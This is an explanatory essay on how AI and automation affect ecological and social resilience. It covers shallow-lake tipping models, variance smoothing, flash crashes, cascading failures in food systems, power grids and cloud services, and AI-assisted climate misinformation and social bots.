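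A narrow goal isn't always harmful. Cox notes that American conservation law often protects a single species in the hope of preserving the habitat it needs. By the same reasoning, a lake controller rewarded for underwater plant cover would have to keep the water clear, while one rewarded for this year's fish catch would not. Cox also doubts that handing control to local users or private companies solves the problem, because both can get stuck treating symptoms.

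Whether efficiency has to reduce resilience, a concern in the 2021 Stockholm paper, may depend on how the control works. Holling points out that five mechanisms regulate the temperature of warm-blooded animals, from evaporative cooling to metabolic heat. None is especially efficient, but their ranges overlap, so the body doesn't depend on any one of them. This arrangement needs ten times the metabolic energy of a cold-blooded animal, and a designer trying to make it more efficient would probably start by removing the overlap.

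### A lake in one equation

The shallow lake shows how control can fail without any obvious mistake. Economists study it too, among them Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*. A standard equation for the change in a lake's phosphorus is:

dx/dt = *a* − *bx* + *x*²/(1 + *x*²)

Here *x* is the phosphorus in the water, *a* is the load arriving from farms and towns, and *b* is the rate at which phosphorus settles or flows out. The last term is phosphorus that the sediment releases back into the water. This release is small while the water is clear, rises steeply as *x* grows, and then levels off. The units are scaled, so the numbers don't correspond to grams or years.

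Set *b* to 0.6 and raise the load so slowly that the lake always has time to settle. The table follows the clear state.

| Load (*a*) | Phosphorus in the clear lake (*x*) | Sudden extra phosphorus needed to tip it | Recovery rate after a small shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.13 | no murky state exists | 0.36 |
| 0.08 | 0.19 | no murky state exists | 0.24 |
| 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
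| 0.102 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

As the load rises from 0.09 to 0.10, phosphorus in the water increases by about a third, while the shock needed to tip the lake into a murky state shrinks by two thirds. At a load of about 0.1021, the clear state disappears, and phosphorus climbs from 0.41 to 1.02 without any further increase in the load. Returning the load to 0.10 doesn't clear the water, because the murky state is stable there too. The lake clears only when the load falls below about 0.0897, about 12 percent below the level at which the clear state disappeared.

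These results depend on *b*. Above about 0.65, the lake changes smoothly. Below 0.5, a murky lake stays murky even if the load falls to zero. Managers still have to find out whether recycling in their own lake is strong enough for the results to apply.

### Why clear-water data give little warning

Suppose a controller learns from years in which the load varied between 0.04 and 0.08. A straight line through the ends of that range fits the data well. At a load of 0.11, the line predicts phosphorus of 0.28 and a curve that also bends with the data predicts 0.33, but the actual level is 1.08.

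More training data from the same range would do little to fix this, because phosphorus release from the sediment is a minor process in that range but the most important one in the murky lake. The sediment supplies about an eighth of the phosphorus entering the water at a load of 0.04 and just under a third at 0.08, but more than four fifths after the jump.

An algorithm with the right equation could calculate the threshold, but it would need accurate parameter values. If *b* is 0.58 instead of 0.6, an error of about 3 percent, the clear state ends at a load of 0.094 instead of 0.102. A controller using 0.6 that kept the load 5 percent below its calculated threshold would still push the lake out of the clear state.

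Successful control can also hide the trend. Suppose software runs a treatment plant and is set to hold a lake's phosphorus at 0.25. As the load from the surrounding land rises from 0.095 to 0.12, the water looks the same, but the plant has to remove more than seven times as much phosphorus. If the plant fails at the lower load, the lake settles at 0.28 and stays clear, but if it fails at the higher load, the lake turns murky. Anyone who read the plant's records could see this danger in advance, so managers should monitor how much phosphorus the plant removes as well as the level in the lake.

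### Moving variation from short periods to long ones

In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) used models of a lake, a fishery and a rangeland to test a related danger, that smoothing fluctuations within a system's "safe operating space" may change the boundaries of that space. The safe operating space is the range of conditions in which a system is unlikely to cross a known threshold.

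The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin and tracks phosphorus in both water and sediment. Without random shocks, the lake stays clear at phosphorus loads below 1.47 grams per square metre a year and becomes permanently murky above 1.84. A hypothetical sewage plant operator adjusts the discharge to counter recent shocks, which makes water quality steadier from year to year. Swings lasting less than about six years shrink, but longer ones grow, and the lake starts leaving the clear state at lower loads.

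Longer swings are dangerous because pushes in the same direction add up. Four shocks of +1, −1, +1 and −1 largely cancel as they arrive. In the order +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same shocks push the lake further before any of them cancel. Making each year more like the last removes sudden jumps, but it also makes bad years more likely to follow one another.

In the fishery model, smoothing either the environmental shocks or the catch caused the population to collapse at a lower harvesting intensity. In the rangeland model, managers steadied the grass by controlling woody plants, for example with fire or herbicide. Grass then collapsed at a lower density of cattle, whereas without this management it declined gradually. When managers instead allowed more short-term variation, grass stayed abundant at all simulated cattle densities.

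Engineers call a version of this the waterbed effect, in which reducing variation at some timescales increases it at others. A mathematical law describes the effect for linear systems. Carpenter and colleagues say that no equally complete theory exists for ecosystems, which are non-linear, so their result relies on simulations.

All three models have built-in thresholds and come from a small family of models. In one version of the fishery model, smoothing the catch also slightly raised the average harvest, so reduced variation was not the only cause of the extra collapses. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that managers of many ecosystems can't alter environmental shocks directly. Their comparison also holds the load or the harvesting intensity fixed. A manager could both smooth the fluctuations and cut the load, which would restore the lost safety but give up some production.

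The study supports the warning that an algorithm rewarded for steady output over two to four years could make a collapse more likely while meeting its target every year. Rewarding it over several decades would favor strategies that allow some bad seasons, provided its model of the ecosystem included the threshold.

Carpenter and colleagues add that managers learn less when conditions are steady. In the Goulburn-Broken catchment in Australia, farmers built an irrigation system well suited to the market and weather risks of a few valuable crops. Standardized production made the groundwater salty and brought the region close to a threshold. This case did not involve machine learning, so it is evidence about narrow optimization in general.

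### Too fast and too small

Ecologists use a broader term, "scale mismatch", which Cumming, Cumming and Redman (2006) apply in *Scale mismatches in social-ecological systems* to cases where the scales of management and environmental change do not align and the system works worse as a result. Mismatches in time and in space need different remedies.

A mismatch in time arises when a controller learns and acts on a shorter timescale than the process that matters. Suppose a lake's clarity declines by 1 percent a year, while weather moves it up or down by about 10 percent from year to year. With five years of data, the uncertainty in the estimated trend is about 3 percent a year, which is too large to detect the decline. With twenty years, the uncertainty falls to about 0.4 percent a year, and the decline can be detected. Using a sensor that takes a reading every ten minutes hardly reduces the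 number of years needed, because five years of data still cover only five summers.

A mismatch in space can occur even if everyone plans for the long term. A farmer may think fifty years ahead but control only a small part of the land that drains into the lake. Software that optimizes each farm separately does not account for the lake. A single regional model may instead apply one limit to lakes with different thresholds.

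AI could help more with the spatial problem. One system can combine data from hundreds of farms and work out where cutting fertilizer would help the lake most, if the farmers agree to share data and someone has authority to act. AI cannot speed up the collection of the next twenty summers of observations, although old records and sediment cores can partly replace them.

### Markets that crash in seconds

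Finance provides the best-documented case of machines acting faster than people can supervise them. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A joint report by the US securities and futures regulators that September traced the trigger to an automated order to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

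High volume usually means that many buyers are available, but that afternoon fast trading programs were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Because volume rose, the selling program sold faster. Like the fishery manager who watches only the catch, it followed a fast variable that no longer reflected the condition of the system. The slide in futures stopped after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

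Smaller events of this kind may be common. Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, counted 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in individual American shares between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. They interpreted these events as signs that machines in the market interact too fast for people to intervene. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blamed similar events largely on trading rules and the division of trading among many exchanges. Speed and market rules could both have contributed.

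Galaz brought this literature into the Stockholm work. In *Superconnected, Complex and Ultrafast* (2017), he and the political scientist Jon Pierre examined the governance of such markets. They used the term "hyperfunctionality" to draw attention to markets that become hard to govern because they are so fast and highly connected, even when no component has broken.

Automated control usually affects ecosystems much more slowly than it affects markets. A faulty trading program can do its damage before anyone notices, but a tractor takes hours to spread the wrong amount of fertilizer and the crop takes weeks to respond, so someone usually has time to stop the machine. The exceptions are systems that people already control minute by minute, such as fish cages, greenhouses and irrigation gates. Fast markets can also affect land through crop prices, as in Galaz's hypothetical example of the trading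 error.

Ecosystems also recover more slowly than markets. The share prices recovered the same afternoon, whereas Lake Veluwe took about two decades. Pausing trading works because buyers return once they have had time to think, but pausing fertilizer use does not remove the phosphorus already in the sediment. The main danger for ecosystems is therefore harm that builds up too slowly for anyone to notice, and finance offers little evidence about such harm.

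### AI as an early warning

Machine learning might also detect that slow harm. In 2025, Galaz and colleagues discussed detecting Earth-system tipping points as one use of AI. The basic idea is older than the technology. A lake near its threshold recovers more slowly from small shocks, as the table shows, so its fluctuations last longer and grow larger. In the lake model, the variance of small fluctuations is about six times as great at a load of 0.10 as at 0.06, even though the water is still clear.

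Tight control weakens this signal. If software corrects each deviation quickly enough to add 1 to the recovery rate, the variance rises by only about 28 percent between the same two loads. The lake is safer while the software works, but its fluctuations no longer show how it would behave without it. Carpenter and colleagues list the loss of such indicators among the drawbacks of managing variance. An agency that wants both control and warning could leave some comparable lakes uncontrolled, or relax the controls briefly while the load is still low.

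In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, Bury and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on simulated data from many randomly generated systems, then tested it on other models and on real records, including sediments and ancient climate data. The network gave more reliable warnings than the usual statistics and could indicate what kind of transition was approaching. Training on simulations gives the network examples of collapse to learn from, which partly solves the problem of clear-water data. However, the method still relies on real ecosystems resembling the simulated ones.

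Some systems tip because conditions change too quickly, without first crossing the kind of threshold that slows recovery. In *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping*, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that neural networks could predict such transitions in simple models where the usual warning signals fail. Predicting when a system will tip is harder, and Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) concluded that historical data leave too much uncertainty to do this for major parts of the Earth system.

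Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms if shifts are rare. If 20 of 1,000 lakes will turn murky within ten years, a detector that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others would flag 18 lakes correctly and 98 incorrectly. About one warning in six would be right. That is accurate enough for deciding where to take sediment samples, which are cheap, but probably not to justify requiring every farmer around the 116 flagged lakes to cut production.

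Sampling the sediment also measures a slow variable directly, without waiting for the lake to start fluctuating. An algorithm could combine those samples with land-use records to set a limit on the phosphorus load, and the fast controller could then operate within that limit. The limit would need a wide margin because a 3 percent error moved the threshold so far in the model. Farmers would lose production every year because of that margin, whether or not the lake would otherwise have crossed the threshold.

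## Cascading failures in food systems and infrastructure

A cascade is a failure that triggers further failures along the links of a network. For example, a fault in an electricity grid or a cloud service may stop a treatment plant that keeps a lake clear hundreds of kilometres away. Galaz and colleagues warn about cascades, and most of the theory behind their warning comes from nuclear plants and other engineered systems, whose failures are far better documented than those of farm software.

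### How one failure leads to another

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, argues that some technologies will have major accidents however carefully people run them. Perrow developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He blamed two properties, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011). Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects many others.

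A small accident at a German theme park in November 2026 involved this kind of hidden interaction. *Microsoft's Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a broadcaster's report that an automatic system put too much chlorine into a pool. A warning system should have sent an email, but Microsoft's email service was down worldwide. Fifteen guests were hurt, and four of them went to hospital. Microsoft had nothing to do with the dosing, so an engineer checking the pump would have had little reason to consider the email provider.

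Tight coupling depends partly on time. PSNet's patient safety page *Normal Accidents* applies the term to processes that must finish within a certain period once started. By that test, a lorry full of fresh fish is tightly coupled and a warehouse of tinned tomatoes is loosely coupled.

Failures also spread when the remaining parts of a system have to take over a failed part's load. Suppose four power lines can each carry 100 units and each is carrying 75. If one fails, the other three carry 100 each, which is their limit. If each had been carrying just one unit more, the other three would each have to carry more than 101, and all of them could fail.

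Parts of a system can also fail together without affecting one another, because they share a supplier, a signal or a piece of software. This looks like a cascade but needs a different remedy. For example, isolating farms from one another does not help if they have all lost the same satellite signal.

Perrow was pessimistic about remedies because he thought safeguards add complexity and can themselves cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues accept this criticism of backup devices, but point out that engineers can also simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. Their example is air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors with limited contact between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes.

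Loosening one set of links between parts of a system may leave another intact. On 13 November 2026, a fault in the US Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The airspace sectors were separate but depended on the same ground network.

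### When a cascade stops dying out

A simple branching rule shows how sharply the danger can rise. Suppose each failure causes *R* further failures on average. The first failure causes *R* more, those cause *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total is:

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

The last column of the table assumes that the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counting rare events.

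| *R* | Expected total number of failures | Chance that the first failure causes no others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% |

Raising *R* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the expected total, but someone watching everyday faults would hardly notice, because about four in ten still stop at once. The total rises because a few cascades become very long. At an *R* of 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade can run through much of the network. Even at an *R* of 1.1, about 82 percent of cascades die out by chance, so a manager could see several harmless faults in a row and conclude that the system was safe.

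New links between networks can raise *R* even if each network stays as reliable as before. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) accounts for this with a separate *R* for each pair of failure types. If a power network and a communications network each have an *R* of 0.5, one initial failure leads to an expected total of 2. If the networks are then connected so that each failure in one also causes 0.4 failures in the other, every failure causes 0.9 more and the expected total rises to 10. Engineers could miss this change if they tested each network alone, because they would still measure 0.5.

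On a real grid, *R* can be low. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) analysed 10,942 automatic line outages at a large North American utility over 14 years, and treated outages less than an hour apart as one cascade. Each outage led to 0.28 more on average (*R* = 0.28), so one initial outage became about 1.4 in total. In 84 percent of cascades, no further outages followed the initial ones.

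In cascades involving bad weather, *R* was 0.55, compared with 0.13 in the rest. Part of the gap may come from the method. A storm can bring down several lines independently within an hour, as Dobson and colleagues acknowledge. A cascade was also classed as weather-related if it included even one weather-related outage, and long cascades have more chances to include one. Still, an average can hide dangerous periods. If *R* is 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half, the expected total is about 5.6, compared with 2 if *R* stays at the average of 0.5.

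The branching rule also leaves out where the lines run and how much they carry. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model*, included both in simulations of several model grids, each built to survive the loss of any single line. Removing two lines at random overloaded another only about 3 percent of the time, but once a cascade began, it had a considerable chance of becoming very large. In models based on the western US grid, the largest blackouts typically took out about 40 percent of the lines if all overloaded lines failed at once, and about 6 percent if they failed one at a time, with the current redistributing itself after each failure. Automation that makes many devices react at the same moment could therefore do harm even if each reaction is sensible.

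### Few species, few suppliers, long links

Stockholm researchers had described the food system as a single connected network before they wrote about AI in it. *Anatomy and resilience of the global production ecosystem* (Nyström, Jouffray et al., 2019) uses "global production ecosystem" to mean all the farms, forests, fisheries and fish farms that supply food, fuel and fibre. It argues that this ecosystem has become homogeneous and highly connected, and that its internal feedbacks have weakened. For example, a farmer can mask declining soil with more fertilizer, and a shopper on another continent sees no sign of the decline.

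The Stockholm Resilience Centre's research summary *An altered planetary anatomy* (2019) reports that pigs supply 40 percent of the world's meat and chickens 34 percent, and that 30 species supply more than 80 percent of farmed fish and shellfish. Seed supply is also concentrated, with four companies controlling more than half of the world's seeds, according to DW's *Who controls the world's food supply?* (2021).

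Fish farms increasingly buy feed made from crops, so a drought in a soybean region can raise costs for a salmon farm that has plenty of water. Trade also lets the farm buy feed from elsewhere, and Nyström and colleagues accept that the system produces high and predictable supplies in the short term. They argue that in the longer term, several shocks may arrive together and leave no unaffected region to buy from. This is hard to test because there is only one global food system, so nobody can compare it with a less connected one.

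AI can change such a network in three ways. It can add a node that a supermarket's stock depends on, such as a program that decides how many lettuces to order. It can add a link, as when a farm sends its sensor data away for analysis because, as Galaz and colleagues note, the computing power is rarely on the farm. It can also create a common point of failure if competing grocers or thousands of farms rent the same model, which is the infrastructure version of algorithmic monoculture. Schön and colleagues likewise expect the dominance of a few advanced models and datasets to amplify systemic risks.

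AI services are also not very dependable yet. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists several outages of Anthropic's Claude in August and one of Google's Gemini. Such an outage does little harm to a farmer who can wait a day for advice, but it could ruin a crop if an irrigation system needs an answer every ten minutes and has no safe default.

### What happened to the food

Galaz and colleagues' main real-world example is the ransomware attack that closed many American meat plants in June 2021. Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The attack hit JBS, the world's largest meat company, which processed about a fifth of American beef. JBS discovered the attack on 30 May and shut down systems in the United States and Australia, so the harm spread through one company's plants on two continents. Most plants were running again within four days. JBS paid an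 $11 million ransom but estimated that it had lost less than one day's production. The attack exploited digital dependence and concentrated ownership, and would have worked just as well if JBS had used no AI.

The solar storm of May 2024 caused a shared failure rather than a cascade. Eruptions on the sun disturbed the upper atmosphere on 10 and 11 May, making satellite positioning too inaccurate for tractors that need to place rows to within a few centimetres. It was the middle of the planting season in the American Midwest, and many farmers stopped and waited for the signal to recover, which it did as the storm passed. Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, estimated the average loss at about $17,000 per affected farm. Farms with older equipment could keep planting, an unplanned example of the response diversity that ecologists value.

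Two months later, on 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines one by one. Most of the computers were working again within ten days. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, and the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's product uses machine learning to detect attacks, but the crash was caused by an ordinary programming error, not a model's output.

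Cyberattacks on food distributors have done more to empty shelves. United Natural Foods, the main supplier of the American grocer Whole Foods, found intruders in its network in June 2025 and took its systems offline. Shops ran short of goods because they could not order normally. The distributor restored its main systems in about three weeks and estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales.

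A similar attack in October 2026 hit Ahold Delhaize, which owns grocers in the United States and Europe. *Cyber incident hits grocery stores in US, Netherlands and Belgium* (Martin, 2026) reports disruption to distribution centres, online orders and in-store pricing, though shops stayed open. The company had switched off some systems as a precaution, so it was unclear how much of the disruption came from the attack itself. A week later, according to *Ahold Delhaize confirms 'malicious actions' behind cyber outages affecting grocery brands* (Martin, 2026), online services were back in Belgium but still down at the American brands, and Dutch home deliveries were not due to resume for several more days. The company gave no figure for the cost.

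Cold storage is a more worrying target because food spoils within hours. *Cyberattack hits French supermarkets* (Holland, 2026) reports an attack that affected refrigeration at several shops in October, and *European supermarket fridges hit by new cyber attacks* (Bhowmik, 2026) describes more attacks in several countries three weeks later. Connecting fridges to the internet helps shops spot failing compressors early, but it also gives attackers a way in.

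The Microsoft outage of mid-November 2026 was much larger than any of these attacks, but it disrupted the food supply less. Haranas attributes it to a recent server update, a bug that overwhelmed the servers, and reduced capacity from an unrelated problem. Some servers became unavailable and others then overloaded, as in the example of the four power lines. The outage lasted more than 24 hours, and companies that sell Microsoft's services said it cost customers millions of dollars. But in *Microsoft outage hits global food and drink* (Robinson, 2026), a manager at a large British fresh food supplier expected trouble with communication, not with filling orders, since many food companies process orders on their own systems. Asda's supermarkets operated normally and had no supply problems, though new customers could not register online.

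The size of an outage is a poor guide to its effect on food supply. Losing email for a day matters less than losing one distributor's ordering system for three weeks, and a shop can cope with either for longer if its staff still know how to order by telephone.

### Power grids and data centres

The largest recent cascade in Europe began on 28 April 2025, when the voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high and generators disconnected themselves to avoid damage. Each disconnection raised the voltage further for the remaining generators. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within minutes, and operators did not fully restore the grid until the following morning. Every generator did what its owner had set it to do, and the cascade required neither an attacker nor machine learning. The Spanish employers' federation estimated the cost at about €1.6 billion.

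AI affects the power system partly through its demand for electricity. In July 2024, a line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power within seconds, removing some 1,500 megawatts of demand. Operators had to reduce generation to control the voltage, and staff had to reconnect the data centres by hand, but there was no blackout. The centres ran many kinds of computing besides AI, and protective settings rather than an AI model triggered the switch. However, the centres reacted together, a pattern that made blackouts larger in Kornbluth and colleagues' simulations, and more AI means more such demand in the same places.

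Failures also pass from the grid to data centres. In October 2026 an underground cable fault cut the main power supply to one of Google's London data centres. Haranas reports that badly configured control logic then delayed the return of power, and services used by banks, hospitals and Royal Mail had problems for about six hours. At the internet company Cloudflare in February, a clean-up program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every address on a list. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses before engineers stopped it, and the outage also lasted six hours. Haranas gives no separate cost for either outage. Both were failures of simple automation, which follows fixed rules. A learning system might have recognized that deleting every address was abnormal, or it might have failed in a less obvious way.

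### Where AI comes in

AI contributed indirectly to some of the outages of November 2026. AI tools had been finding security flaws in widely used software, and organizations rushed to fix the flaws before attackers could use them. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed such repairs for a failure of the National Security Agency's internal network. In *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI That Caused the Massive Outages*, Tangermann (2026) quotes a congressional official as saying that there were more patches "than the system was designed for".

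The headline goes further than the evidence. Microsoft said that AI and AI agents did not cause its outage, and traced it to a defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer. The government said it had no sign that the month's outages were linked. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, reports the view that the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence". Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, also thinks the outages were probably unconnected, but that the weaknesses behind them may be connected. That reading seems fair. AI increased the number of repairs that people had to make quickly, and old systems with little slack absorbed them poorly.

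None of these events is known to have begun with an AI system's decision about an ecosystem or a food chain, so none is known to be an example of the failure Galaz and colleagues described as a possibility, one spreading through a regional food supply. But the events are a biased sample, because journalists report outages, which everyone notices. If a model ordered too little feed or recommended the wrong planting date and the effects spread through a region, reports would probably blame the weather or the market.

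Such a cascade could plausibly start with an ordering program. Suppose a shop sells 100 crates a day and keeps three days' worth in stock. If sales rise to 110 one day, a program that treats the increase as permanent orders 140 crates: 110 to replace those sold and 30 to raise the stock from 300 to 330. The wholesaler's demand has now risen by 40 crates, and if its program follows the same rule, it orders 260. A 10 percent rise in sales has become a 160 percent rise in orders two steps up the chain, and farmers may plant or slaughter for demand that never existed. Economists call this amplification the bullwhip effect, and it also occurs when people place the orders.

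Shoppers can set off a cascade by panic-buying. Miller (2026), in *Shoppers were panic-buying after ground stop, tech outages, analysts say*, reports that people hoarded emergency supplies after the November outages, so failures in aviation and email affected shops whose own computers still worked. A forecasting model trained on ordinary weeks might treat the rush as lasting demand. A model that also had data on the outages could classify the rush as temporary and order less, which would stop the bullwhip effect at the first shop. Whether AI amplifies or dampens such swings depends on what information the buyer gives it and whether someone checks unusual orders before they go out.

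### Links that help a system recover

A connected system can also get help from outside. After drone strikes damaged Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, customers moved their work to other Amazon data centres. Spain restarted its grid partly with power from France and Morocco. A country with no trade links is protected from crop failures abroad, but it can't import food when its own crops fail.

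Connections between systems spread failures more readily than they spread help. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed machines within minutes, but repairs took days because crashed computers could not receive the fix over the network. Digital repairs can fail in this way whenever they depend on the system that has broken. Physical help is limited by spare supply, since a power grid can draw electricity from a neighbour only if the neighbour has some to spare.

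AI that detects faults early could prevent many failures near the threshold. Cutting *R* from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected total from 10 failures to 5, the same reduction as preventing half of all initial failures. A detector can lower *R* by spotting an overloaded line in time for an operator to reduce the load. It can also do harm if its false alarms disconnect healthy equipment, because the rest of the network then has to carry more load. The grid operator would need to measure both effects in the same trial.

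Rerouting is harder to judge by looking at one company at a time. Suppose a port closes and 60 ships must unload elsewhere. Three nearby ports can each take 25 extra ships. A planner who sees all the traffic can send 20 to each, and none has to wait. If every shipping company uses similar software that picks the nearest open port, all 60 go to the same port and 35 have to wait, perhaps carrying fruit. Better predictions won't fix this unless the companies share their plans or someone has the authority to assign ships to ports.

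A simpler protection is the ability to work without the software. Ben Fletcher of the trade body Logistics UK told Robinson that many food businesses train for unexpected events and keep manual processes ready. That ability may fade as ordering becomes automatic and the people who used to do it retire. A grocer could test whether it still has the ability by switching off the ordering program at a few depots for a day, with warning, and recording how much food still reached the shops.

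## AI, climate misinformation and collective action

Stockholm researchers worry that false claims about the climate, or about a local environmental problem, could keep people from dealing with it together. This damage is slower than that of hoarding after an outage, which can cause a shortage even if every machine in the supply chain works. Their 2021 discussion paper counted such misinformation as a fifth risk, and their later work lists it among the traps that societies have built for themselves.

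AI could undermine collective action in several steps. Suppose a town council wants to limit the phosphorus that farms send into a lake. An opponent uses a language model to write thousands of messages that blame the lake's algae on something else. Automated accounts post them, and recommender systems, which choose what each user of a platform sees, show them to people who tend to react to angry posts. Some residents begin to doubt that phosphorus is the cause or grow angry with the council. Farmers who were ready to use less fertilizer suspect that their neighbours won't. The council postpones the vote, and the lake turns murky. Any of these steps could fail to happen, so showing that AI can write convincing misinformation is not enough to show that the lake will be harmed.

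### Cheap text and limited attention

The first step, producing convincing misinformation, is the least disputed. *Mapping Emerging Climate Misinformation Playbooks in the Global South* (2026) describes AI as making false content almost free to produce, and cites research finding that people often can't tell such content from human writing.

It is less clear whether AI-written misinformation is more convincing than what people already wrote. The same paper cites evidence that AI-written falsehoods contain more emotion and detail, which makes them look more credible. However, in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 2,000 AI-written false claims scored slightly lower for believability than real claims that fact-checkers had examined. The raters were simulated people, so this result is weak evidence about human readers.

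Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. There was already more false material than anyone could read, and most people see little of it because they get their news from mainstream sources. Those who look for it usually distrust institutions or like what it says about their opponents, and they could easily find it before generative AI. On this view, demand and distribution limit the harm, and AI doesn't change either very much. Michael Tesler (2017) attributed much of the American public's doubt about climate change to cues from politicians, who can reach an audience without AI.

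Simple arithmetic partly supports this argument. Suppose someone sees 300 posts a day and 1 percent of all available posts are climate falsehoods. If AI multiplies the number of these falsehoods by ten and the feed picks posts at random, this person will see about 27 a day instead of 3. But if the feed picks posts to suit the person's interests, the new falsehoods will mostly replace old ones, and the person will still see about 3 a day.

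The argument is weaker where falsehoods used to be scarce. Few people would have bothered to write a hundred fake letters about one lake or produce propaganda in a language with few speakers, and people have had little time to write in the first hours of a flood. AI could make a real difference in these cases by making falsehoods faster and easier to produce. The known examples so far are modest. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) identifies one item about climate policy in its dataset, an AI-made claim that the government was about to ban people from taking more than two flights a year.

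### Social bots

Social bots, automated accounts that pose as people on social media, became a concern in climate politics well before ChatGPT. Scientific American's *Twitter Bots Are a Major Source of Climate Disinformation* reported that suspected bots posted roughly a quarter of all tweets about climate change in the weeks around Donald Trump's announcement that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. That figure includes tweets on every side of the argument and does not measure how many people read them.

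Estimates of bot activity depend on the detection method. When bots are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections, as they can in early warnings for lakes. Daume, Bjersér and Galaz (2023), in *Mapping the automation of Twitter communications on climate change*, reviewed research on bots in environmental discussions and found no common, comparable methods for measuring their impact. They thought this encouraged simplistic claims about how bots affect public opinion.

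*Automated framing of climate change?* (Daume, Galaz and Bjersér, 2023) examines the Twitter discussion of Australia's 2019–2020 bushfires. Most of the discussion treated the fires as a climate issue, while climate denial made up a small share and got little amplification. Suspected bots supported climate action as well as opposing it, and they amplified posts that appealed to sympathy or humour more than other posts. Users also amplified tweets about bots spreading denial more than the denial that bots actually spread. People following the discussion could easily have overestimated how much of it was fake, which would itself give them a reason to distrust it.

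*Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) followed activists who replied to bots or mentioned them in discussions of the Extinction Rebellion protests. It found that these encounters soured the activists' mood but did not change how much they took part. The paper describes the cumulative effect as profound, but it infers this from how much bots post, and the activists' steady engagement gives some reason to doubt it.

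The Stockholm group prepared the report *AI could create a perfect storm of climate misinformation* for the 2023 Nobel Prize Summit on truth, trust and hope. It warned about bots that use generative AI to write personalized, human-like posts. The group's evidence came from older and cruder bots, so the warning was a forecast. The Stockholm Resilience Centre now says that automation's influence on climate discussions is far more complicated than the media have reported, and that social bots only partly drive misinformation and polarization. Newer bots may be more effective, but the bushfire study would be difficult to repeat today because these bots are harder to detect and Twitter (now X) ended free data access for researchers in 2023.

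### Feeds and feelings

Recommender systems probably matter more than bots, since they determine how many people see a post, whoever wrote it. ASIS International reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied YouTube videos with misleading claims about extreme weather and found that nearly one in three came with a recommendation for more climate denial or misinformation. Because the researchers started from misleading videos, the figure does not measure how often an ordinary viewer reaches one.

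*Artificial intelligence, digital social networks, and climate emotions* (Galaz, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI's main effect may be on how people feel about climate change. Recommender systems select posts that get a reaction, which are often hopeful, outraged or frightening, and generative AI can supply more of them. These emotions then spread between people and affect whether they act. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of the article, *New paper* (2025), emotional posts helped the school strike movement Fridays for Future attract millions of supporters, but the same systems can also increase anxiety and hostility between political camps.

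This research framework does not measure how much AI changes people's emotions. Other studies test parts of it, with mixed results. Van Eck, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) compared 2,633 posts from 18 climate blogs with 167,000 tweets in *Platform Cultures and Emotional Communication About Climate Change*. The blogs used more of every kind of emotional language, although they have no recommender and the researchers had expected the tweets to be more emotional. The study did not examine which tweets the platform promoted, so recommenders could still select the angriest ones.

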